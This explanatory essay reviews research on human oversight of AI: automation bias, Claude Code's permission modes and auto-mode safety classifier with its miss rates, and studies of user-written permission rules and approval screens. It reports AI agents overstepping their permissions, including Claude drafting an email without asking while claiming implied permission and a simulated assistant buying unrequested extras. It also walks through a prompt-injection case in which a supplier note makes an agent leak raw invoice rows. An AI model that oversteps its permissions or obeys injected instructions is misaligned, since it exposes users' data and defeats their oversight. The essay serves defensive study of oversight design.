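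In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Miller and a colleague compared this design with AI recommendations. The 290 participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, which included words planted to suggest false themes. One group had no AI. The others had a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with a tool for exploring alternatives, or evidence to explore with no recommendation. The assistance, generated in advance by GPT-4, was right 70% of the time. Participants practised on ten puzzles with feedback and then did ten without feedback.

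All five groups were about equally accurate, but they differed in how much evidence they required before accepting a theme. People without AI were very reluctant to accept one, with a criterion of about 1.16. Showing a recommendation lowered the criterion to about 0.97, and showing a recommendation with an explanation lowered it to about 0.82. The hypothesis-driven group's criterion, about 1.07, did not differ significantly from that of people without AI.

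Assuming a person has a sensitivity of 1, this shift in criterion from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise the share of real themes they accept from about 25% to 37%, and the share of false themes they accept from about 5% to 9%. With the same shift, a reviewer asked "Is this file safe to send?" would block fewer harmless files but let through nearly twice as many harmful ones.

The researchers call the shift a hidden bias, but it isn't always harmful. If real and false themes were equally common and both errors equally bad, the best criterion would be zero, so the recommendations would have moved people in the right direction. The danger is that nobody chooses the shift. People with recommendations, with or without explanations, lowered their criterion further between practice and test.

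Knowing more about such puzzles made people better at telling real themes from false ones but did not change their criterion. The participants were members of the public, so this is weak evidence about professionals. But at MIT Solve, too, the AI affected experts and students similarly.

People using the hypothesis-driven design spent 48.5 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people given a bare recommendation. The hypothesis-driven group's sensitivity improved the most between practice and test, although the groups did not differ significantly overall. The extra 20 seconds may be worthwhile for a few serious decisions, but would add more than five hours to a batch of 1,000 approvals.

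People can still follow the AI into a mistake when it gives evidence without a recommendation. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), an earlier test in which people rated house prices, participants used the AI's evidence more often in the hypothesis-driven design than when they had a recommendation. When that evidence favored a wrong answer, many chose that answer. Some people who did get a recommendation rejected it after looking at the facts about the house, for example because the model had not accounted for the building's age. The hypothesis-driven design therefore depends on accurate evidence that includes the important facts.

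### Answering for the decision

Reviewers may also check more carefully if they expect to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in a laboratory experiment with an automated aid (*Accountability and Automation Bias*, 2000). They counted errors of omission, where people missed a problem because the aid had not reported it, and errors of commission, where people followed the aid although more reliable information contradicted it. Participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors.

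Accountability before elections did not noticeably improve bail judges' decisions, perhaps because voters do not hold judges accountable for accuracy, whereas the experimenters held their participants accountable for it. To get the laboratory result, an employer would have to examine needless rejections as well as harmful approvals.

Paying people for accuracy has a similar but limited effect. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, people sought and followed the AI's advice less, answered more accurately and said "I don't know" more often, though still far less often than people without AI. Rewarding a narrower result can backfire. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as lenders, with an AI that predicted which borrowers would default. Explanations showing that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers led participants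 to override it more often. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, participants sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations.

Requiring people to justify each decision is an obvious way to hold them accountable for it. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn*, reports on a theoretical model in which having to explain and defend decisions counteracts the damage that AI shortcuts do to managers' judgment. But none of the experiments above tested whether people make better decisions when they must write a reason for accepting or rejecting an AI's output.

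Two of the experiments did require something close to a reason. MIT Solve's screeners had to select the criterion that an application failed, but did not have to justify passing an application. In the word puzzles, people who accepted a theme had to identify the words that supported it. Within each experiment, every group had the same requirement, so neither experiment can show its effect.

At MIT Solve, the requirement may even have increased the AI's influence. A screener working alone who wanted to fail an application had to work out which criterion it failed, whereas GPT-4 supplied one. In the threshold model from the first section, this makes it easier to fail an application but not to pass one, so screeners would fail more applications even if GPT-4 had not changed their opinion of any.

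The closest direct test is still Goodwin's earlier forecasting experiment, where requiring people to justify their decisions worked well. But the program's forecasts came without reasons, and people had to explain themselves only when they departed from a forecast. Clinicians in the antibiotic trial likewise had to give a reason only when they were about to go against the guidelines. Neither study shows what happens when reviewers must justify agreeing with the software, which is the requirement meant to reduce overreliance.

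Requiring a reason should make accepting an output less automatic, but a reviewer can paste the AI's fluent rationale into the reason box. A tool could prevent this by requiring the reason before it shows the rationale, which would combine forced justification with answering first. It could also require something the rationale doesn't contain, such as the page number where an application describes its prototype. The reviewer would then have to open the application, and anyone reading the answer later could check it in seconds.

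## Approval prompts in Claude Code

Few approval prompts require anything as demanding as a page number. In Claude Code, a coding agent, reviewers can add a note when they approve or deny an action but don't have to, according to its developer, Anthropic. In August 2026, the company replaced these prompts as the default on its individual and team plans, shortly after running a study in which people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

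### When Claude Code asks

A coding agent such as Claude Code edits files and runs shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer, from testing a program to deleting or uploading a folder. By default, Claude Code originally asked the user for approval before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

Users can reduce the number of prompts by setting rules. An allow rule lets matching actions run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the action. A programmer might allow the command that runs the project's tests and deny any command that deletes whole folders. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that organisations can distribute such rules to all their developers.

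Users can also switch modes. The documentation from Anthropic describes six:

| Mode | What happens when Claude wants to act |
|---|---|
| Manual | It asks before most file edits, shell commands and uses of the network |
| Accept edits | It edits project files freely but still asks about most shell commands |
| Plan | It studies the project and writes a plan, and edits nothing until the user approves |
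| Auto | A second AI model reviews the action in place of the user |
| Don't ask | It refuses any action that would need a prompt |
| Bypass permissions | It acts without asking, with a few exceptions such as deleting the user's home folder |

Deny rules apply in every mode, including the last. Anthropic named the launch option for that mode `--dangerously-skip-permissions` and recommends it only inside an isolated environment where Claude cannot damage the user's computer.

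### How auto mode decides

The second model in auto mode is a classifier, which judges whether to allow or block an action before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's log of incidents. A user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning abandoned lines of work on a program. Claude listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. In auto mode, such a command goes through these steps:

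1. Claude Code applies the user's rules. It ignores very broad allow rules, such as one for every command that starts the Python programming language, because almost anything could then skip the classifier.
2. It lets Claude read files and edit those inside the project without consulting the classifier, since programmers can usually review and undo such edits later. Some sensitive files are exceptions, including Claude's own settings.
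3. It sends everything else to the classifier. A quick first pass answers only yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second pass reasons through the same material before deciding.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives a reason and looks for a safer route or asks the user.

The branch deletion would reach the third step. The classifier should block it because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

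The classifier works from the user's messages and Claude's actions. Anthropic removes Claude's own explanations so that they can't sway the classifier, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which might contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic tried leaving this material in, the classifier did worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's request. The screeners at MIT Solve, by contrast, read GPT-4's rationales, which could have swayed them.

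A user can lift many blocks by telling Claude that an action is allowed, but has to name the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, to permit a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history, the user has to name the branch. "You can force-push" is not enough. This is much like requiring a reason and not accepting a stock phrase, since the user has to know which branch is at risk. An approval normally covers one action.

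Other blocks are hard denials, which stay in place even when the user asks for the action. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denials and list the servers and code repositories they trust, as Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes.

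After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary prompts return. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action. If Claude is running with nobody at the screen, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude continues with the rest.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with the people it replaced. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

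The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Both therefore stopped 137 of the same commands (143 minus 6), and the rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
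|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers as a second check on everything the classifier allowed would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers would have caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Based on their own catch rate, they should have caught about 16 if their mistakes were independent of the classifier's. Some of the commands probably looked harmless to both.

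About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length. The drop among testers may reflect habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to make the switch. If it came at a fixed time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts by then would include more people who click quickly.

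Habituation within the session cannot explain most of the failures. If everyone had performed at the early rate, testers would have stopped about 180 commands instead of 143. They may have already had a habit of approving commands before the session, or the prompt may have given them too little information.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected sound commands. Claude Code's real users reject 3% of prompts, and nearly all prompts probably concern sound actions. If the testers' false rejection rate was also 3%, their sensitivity was weak (d′ of about 0.8) and they were strongly reluctant to reject commands (a criterion of about 1.5). At that sensitivity, a reviewer who stopped half of the dangerous commands would also reject about 22% of the sound ones, and a reviewer who matched the classifier's 89% would reject about two-thirds of them. The estimate is rough because it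 combines data from two groups of people, but it suggests that telling users to be more suspicious would help little.

### What the comparison leaves open

The study compared the classifier with people reading one plain prompt. It did not test better prompts, such as ones that describe what a command would delete, so it cannot show that people would do this badly with every prompt.

The testers also had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work, because the code was not theirs and, as far as they knew, a mistake would not hurt them. In the threshold model, L was close to zero, so a tester who wanted to finish the session had little reason to stop and read. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful.

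Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, limited to users who had agreed to such use of their data. A model scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

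These users had chosen their mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Anthropic advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when changing important live systems, so users who followed that advice would have done their riskiest work in manual mode. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have had more of these harmful sessions overall. Some manual users may also have had broad allow rules, in which case they never saw the harmful command.

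Anthropic has a commercial interest in auto mode. By its own figures, business customers who use it complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), on the company's website, reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation of its defences against attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads.

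The criticisms cast more doubt on the exact figures than on the ranking of the classifier above people. Better prompts and higher stakes would have to raise people's catch rate more than sixfold for them to match the classifier on commands like these.

### What the classifier gets wrong

The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. The quick first pass alone would have blocked 8.5%. The second pass removes most of those false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through.

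| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,053 commands in the tester study | 11% |
| 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | 12%, then 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier |

The 52 real actions are the most realistic test, and Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate on them "the honest number". With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The first pass missed 6.6% of the same actions, so Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer interruptions. A needless block does little harm here because Claude usually finds another way to do the job, whereas Strom's block on warfarin left patients waiting for treatment.

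In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not asked for a force push. Ambiguous requests should therefore be especially hard for the classifier to judge. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested auto mode in April, before the improvements that followed Apollo's attacks. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites external testing in which the miss rate reached 81% and 36.8% of actions fell outside the classifier's scope.

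Another kind of miss happens when a command's text doesn't show what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old files and rebuilds a program. A separate file in the project defines what "clear out" means, so the same command can remove leftovers that the computer can recreate in one project and the program's source code and its history in another. In the paper's tests, auto mode with a different model as the classifier usually failed to stop harm hidden in this way. A person reading the same command at a plain prompt has no more information than the classifier did.

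### Prompts that users switched off

Data from ordinary use show that many people had stopped relying on the prompts before Anthropic replaced them. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of the actions are routine, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The approval rate is therefore weak evidence on its own, and the settings users choose are better evidence.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as permissive as the first, because a Python program can delete or upload files. It is unclear whether these two percentages are shares of all users or only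 of those with a rule. If they cover all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

A narrow allow rule is a sensible use of the tool. Someone who allows the project's test command has considered one action and decided not to consider it again. A rule for all Python commands is a workaround in the full sense, because the user has considered none of the programs it will let through. Claude Code offers its workarounds in the settings menu, whereas doctors who avoided the chemotherapy template had to find their own. Such workarounds are easy to understand under the threshold model, because every prompt takes a moment's effort and interrupts the user, dozens or hundreds of times a day, and a rule removes all of that at once.

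Kai Zhou's colleagues at the self-driving company Nuro hated Claude Code's approval prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip them. Before auto mode existed, Zhou, an engineer there, had begun building a tool that sent each action to a small AI model. As Vorwerck describes it, the tool approved the routine 90% of actions automatically and sent anything sensitive to a person.

### Why people reject plans

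The same users who reject 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are evidently willing to disagree with it. The difference probably has several causes.

A plan describes in ordinary language what Claude intends to do, so users can compare it with what they wanted. A shell command can be harder to judge because it may be a line of abbreviations whose effects depend on files the user hasn't read. Claude also presents a plan only once for a whole task, before starting work. Users can easily reject it by choosing "No, keep planning" and saying what to change, or they can open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. Rejecting a command stops work that is already under way.

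Plans probably also differ more often from what the user had in mind. Many of the 39% may be requests for a different layout or a simpler method, so the figure doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous plans. It shows only that people engage with a proposal when they have an opinion about it and a convenient way to express it.

Interviews with developers support this explanation. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. They found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning the work with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Developers put considerable effort into planning because it saved them from repairing code later. Some broke a task into small pieces that they could test separately, and one wrote the central part of the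 code himself when the agent kept misunderstanding.

They rarely watched the agent while it worked, which is when permission prompts appear. Most looked at its reasoning only when something seemed wrong, such as an unusually long run. Those who found a mistake midway often had to stop the agent and start again, because correcting the agent did not get it back on course.

Reviewing the finished code was the most common kind of oversight, and developers were more thorough when the stakes were higher. One developer working on a larger system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Developers had a harder time reviewing the agent's code than their own, because they had not written it and had to reread it after every correction.

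Most therefore took shortcuts. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof the code was correct, skimmed summaries of the changes, and trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit".

The first of these shortcuts limits how much an approved plan can guarantee, because a user may study the plan closely and then pay no attention when the agent departs from it. Later review can catch a badly written function but can't undo a password leak, so permission checks matter most for irreversible actions.

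Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks. People who leave an agent running overnight may have to oversee it differently.

### Whether agents make their reviewers worse

Samir Passi, one of the interviewers, also wrote *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* with Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the current design of agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires.

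Their argument begins with what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator still has to take over in the rare cases the machine can't handle. People who use agents also have to do their own work while supervising, and the agent produces plans, logs and explanations faster than they can read them. Their attention fades because most steps need no correction. In time, the argument goes, they also lose the knowledge needed to recognise a mistake.

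Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that training could make this worse. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on their approvals will make the agent produce more output of that kind, which makes careful review even harder. They present this loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

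The evidence for the rest is uneven. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study fits the claim about attention, but a single session is too short to show whether people lose skills over months. For evidence of skill loss, the three rely on developers' accounts and on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, including an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

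They propose that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, examine related actions in batches, take enforced breaks and regularly do the work without AI. They also propose that employers reward careful review instead of sheer output. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise in advance.

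A better objection is that approving routine commands may not be worth keeping as a human job. Fatigue doesn't affect the classifier, and in Anthropic's study the testers' vigilance would have added 6 catches in 1,053. If people get worse at a task that software does far better, the loss is small. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi partly agree, since their remedies include automatic checks and limits on what an agent may do without approval, both meant to save human attention for decisions that need it.

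The objection is weaker for the decisions that auto mode returns to the user. After three blocks in a row, it prompts the user, who may not have looked at the session for hours. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, so many of these prompts are probably false alarms. Approving one also stops the interruptions, so users have much the same incentive to click through as they had with the original prompts, although there are now far fewer prompts.

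Some users choose which actions to review themselves. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when Claude is working on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. Zhou does the same before Claude sends comments on a colleague's code. Both know in advance why those actions matter, and they see prompts only during work they have already decided is risky. The testers had neither advantage, but nobody has measured whether people who review this way catch more problems.

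## Standing permission rules written by users

Kunsman and Zhou decide in advance which of Claude's actions they will check. A standing permission rule builds that kind of decision into the tool. The user states once what an agent may do, and the tool applies that rule to every later action of the same kind. Developers' allow rules for shell commands work this way, but most people could not write one. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a version for people outside the software industry. Its rules cover what an action does, such as spending money, rather than which command or tool the agent uses.

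### Allow, ask or never

Yan's design lets users choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. These choices work like the allow, ask and deny rules in Claude Code. A "never" rule lasts for the rest of the session, so users can't later decide to allow what they have ruled out.

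Some commercial products already have similar settings. Anthropic lets the owners of an organisation's account choose "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for the services Claude connects to, with separate settings for tools that only read and tools that write or delete. For example, a company can let Claude search its email but block it from sending any.

A setting may do less than its label implies. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried the same three options in the Claude chatbot in May and June. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude once created an email draft without asking and said the user's request had implied permission. Anthropic's help page now points to a way to make Claude ask before every use of a tool.

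The software also has to work out which category an action belongs to. Yan built a prototype in which a language model sorts tools by their names and descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. For the experiment with users, Yan set the categories by hand, so these errors could not affect the results.

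### One day with an assistant

The 113 participants lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry. Each spent about 11 minutes on the study, which included supervising a simulated assistant through a day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing travel plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what the user requested, which Yan calls overreach. For example, the assistant needed to book the $35 airport ride, but adding $12 of travel insurance was overreach.

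One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model reviewed the actions first. It let eight run and passed ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach, so users still made every decision about overreach. The third group wrote four rules before the day began. For this group, five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

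| | Approving every action | Review by a model | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Required actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% | At most 97.1% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The 39.6% comes from Yan's counts (97 of 245 actions). The completion figure for the rules group is an upper limit because "never" rules alone blocked 11 of the group's 385 required actions.

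If blocking overreach counts as a catch, people with rules had a catch rate 20 percentage points lower than people asked to approve every action. Yan's statistical model gives the same difference, with a 95% interval from 8 to 32 points. The gap with the model-reviewed group was 14.5 points but was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The rules group did get 40% fewer prompts than people asked to approve every action, but the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance, partly because writing the rules took about half a minute. Yan expects the saving to grow with longer use, since people write their rules only once.

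### Most of the rules said "ask"

| Rule for | Ask | Never | Allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending money | 31 | 3 | 1 |
| Sending or publishing | 31 | 2 | 2 |
| Deleting | 29 | 1 | 5 |
| Private information | 23 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 114 | 16 | 10 |

Yan's counts of blocked and automatic actions imply the split between "never" and "allow" in the first three rows.

The assistant attempted 245 overreach actions in this group, seven for each of the 35 people. Never rules blocked 31 of them and allow rules let 15 run. The other 199 prompted the user for a decision, and people approved 133 and denied 66. In total, 148 overreach actions ran, about 90% of them because a person had approved the prompt.

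"Ask" was a reasonable choice for most categories. A never rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride along with the insurance and a $25 lounge pass, while an allow rule would have paid for all three. Only "ask" could give the right result every time, provided the user answered every prompt correctly. But users who chose it decided nothing in advance. Sixteen of the 35 people chose it for all four categories. Their rules only reduced the number of prompts they faced from 18 to 13, and the five that disappeared were for the harmless actions outside the categories.

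Private information was different because none of the required actions involved it. A "never" rule would have stopped two kinds of overreach without blocking any required action, but only ten people chose one. If everyone had, the group would have blocked 54% of overreach, about as much as the model-reviewed group. The participants could not have known this, since they wrote their rules before seeing what the assistant would do.

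Even participants with firm views often did not turn them into rules. Before writing rules, participants judged two example actions in each category. In 22 cases, a participant answered "never" to both or "allow" to both, but wrote the matching rule in only 11 of them.

### Why people approved more at the prompt

If the rules group had answered its prompts the way the first group did, it would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than the first group. The whole shortfall therefore arose at the prompts, although every group saw the same descriptions of the actions. People with rules approved the largest share of every kind of overreach:

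| Share approved when prompted | Approving every action | Review by a model | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
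| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Yan did not test why, but part of the difference may come from who saw the prompts. The ten people most protective of their private information had set never rules for it and received no prompts about it, so the people who answered those prompts were more permissive. This could have raised the approval rate, but it cannot explain why the group blocked less overreach overall, because that figure includes everything the never rules blocked.

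Writing rules may also have made people feel protected and therefore less careful. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein tested a similar idea about privacy, that people who feel more in control of their information disclose more and can end up more exposed. However, Yan's three groups rated their sense of control about equally high, which counts against this explanation.

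Someone who chose "ask" over "never" has already accepted that such actions are sometimes fine, so they may see the prompt as a sign that the rule is working rather than as a warning. Habituation is a less likely cause, since the rules group answered far fewer prompts than the people who approved everything.

Not every approval was a mistake. Yan counts anything outside the request as overreach, but most people in every group were happy for the assistant to call the airport, and some travellers do want a lounge pass. More worryingly, people in the rules group received 56 prompts for kinds of overreach that they had themselves earlier said the assistant should never carry out, and they approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details.

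The comparison between groups also has a flaw. Yan first assigned people at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone. These later recruits made up 19 of its 35 members. Excluding them gave a similar result, with the rules group blocking 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action. But only 16 of the 94 people in the randomised sample had written rules, about half of what an even split would give. If others gave up at the rule-writing stage, those who stayed may have differed from people in the other two groups.

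The participants had no real money or data at risk, and one short session cannot show how people would revise their rules over months. The three designs also differed in several ways at once, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of writing rules.

### Rules that cover less

People might be more willing to commit to narrower rules. Yan suggests that a tool could detect when a user keeps approving messages to the same person and offer an allow rule for that recipient only, while still requesting approval for messages to new recipients.

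In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) tested narrow rules with 16 people. Their tool, ConLeash, offers a rule when the agent makes a request. For instance, when a request to search a sales folder for prices comes up, the user can allow searches in that folder from then on. A later search of the whole home directory triggers a new prompt.

Participants chose a standing permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% when the only standing permission available covered everything a tool could do. Unlike Yan's participants, they were responding to a specific request, and each rule committed them to less. The percentages measure how often people set a rule, not whether the rule was wise.

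Participants also wrote 48 prohibitions in their own words, such as never sending a particular tax form to anyone. ConLeash enforced 45 of them. The failures included "don't touch my photos", which was too vague for the software to interpret.

### Predicting what the user would say

Software could also learn a user's preferences from past decisions instead of asking for rules. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 203 people whether an assistant could share particular data with particular tools, such as a social security number with a tax program. They could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never". People chose "always" 33.8% of the time and "never" 10.7%, so, like Yan's participants, they usually left the next decision open.

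The researchers then gave a language model some of each person's decisions, along with details such as age and attitude to privacy, and had it predict the rest. A second program supplied likely answers based on people who had decided similarly. Together they predicted 85.1% of 7,563 decisions correctly. A program that always shared would have been right in 69% of those cases. With no past decisions to work from, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time, rising to 77.7% with decisions from one to four earlier requests.

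The predictor made some serious errors despite its overall accuracy. It would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had refused, or about 350 times. It predicted decisions about hobbies perfectly but was right about payment details only 59% of the time, mostly because it withheld details that people were willing to share. On the quarter of requests where it was most confident, it was right 94.4% of the time. A tool that acted only on those predictions would still have to ask the user about the other three-quarters.

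Wu and colleagues tested predictions only against answers of "always" or "never". The test therefore leaves out more than half of people's answers, the ones where they wanted to decide again next time.

A more basic problem is that the predictor counts as correct when it matches what the user would have done, even if the user would have been wrong. In the same study, 97% of people agreed at least once to share data the task did not need. When they wrongly believed the data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. A perfect predictor would repeat these mistakes and remove the prompt where the user might have noticed them. If it were trained on the answers of Yan's rules group, it would approve two-thirds of the overreach.

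To prevent harm, a tool needs a standard other than the user's habits, such as whether the task requires the data. People can partly apply that standard themselves. When they correctly recognised that data was unnecessary, they refused to share it 62.5% of the time. Telling users which data a task needs might therefore protect them better than predicting whether they would share it.

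## What an approval screen shows, and warnings that interrupt

To judge whether an action uses data it shouldn't, a reviewer needs to see where the data came from, and approval prompts usually don't show this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an AI agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. A note from one supplier contains an attacker's instructions, which lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

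The request looks fine because the agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name. The harm depends on how the agent made the file several steps earlier and on the restriction the user set at the start. A standing rule would not help much either, because an "allow" rule for messages to the auditor would let the file through and an "ask" rule would only produce this prompt.

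Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation because a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the request to earlier steps, whereas a local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself.

### Four screens for the same request

Their proposed screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, follows four design principles:

- Restate the user's intent. The screen quotes the original restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
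- Show the exact action. The tool, file and recipient come from a record of what the agent did, never from the agent's own description.
- Put the consequence together. One statement connects the pending action to the earlier steps that matter.
- Keep every claim checkable. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement, and any gaps in the record appear as gaps.

For the invoice file, the statement begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that the agent would send it to the auditor. The screen shows no verdict, so the reviewer still has to compare the statement with the restriction, "summary totals only". In Silver's terms this is informative guidance, but it is close to quasi-suggestive because the restriction appears on the same screen and the conclusion is easy to draw.

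Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, tested the ledger against three other screens. Each person used one screen to make 12 decisions, for 960 in total, and half of the requests were harmful. The simplest screen gave a short description of the action. Another added the exact details, such as the file and recipient. The full log also included the user's restriction and every earlier step in the order they happened. The ledger contained the same facts as the full log, organised around the action's consequence.

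| | Short description | Exact details | Full log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Sound requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score (higher is more demanding) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

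### Most of the gain came from the facts

Harmful approvals were about 31 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the short description. Giving people the facts in a full log accounts for 22.5 of those points. Organising those facts in the ledger accounts for the other 8.3, or 10 fewer harmful approvals out of 120.

After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the ledger may have been no better than the log at preventing them. The evidence that it saved time is a little stronger. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero.

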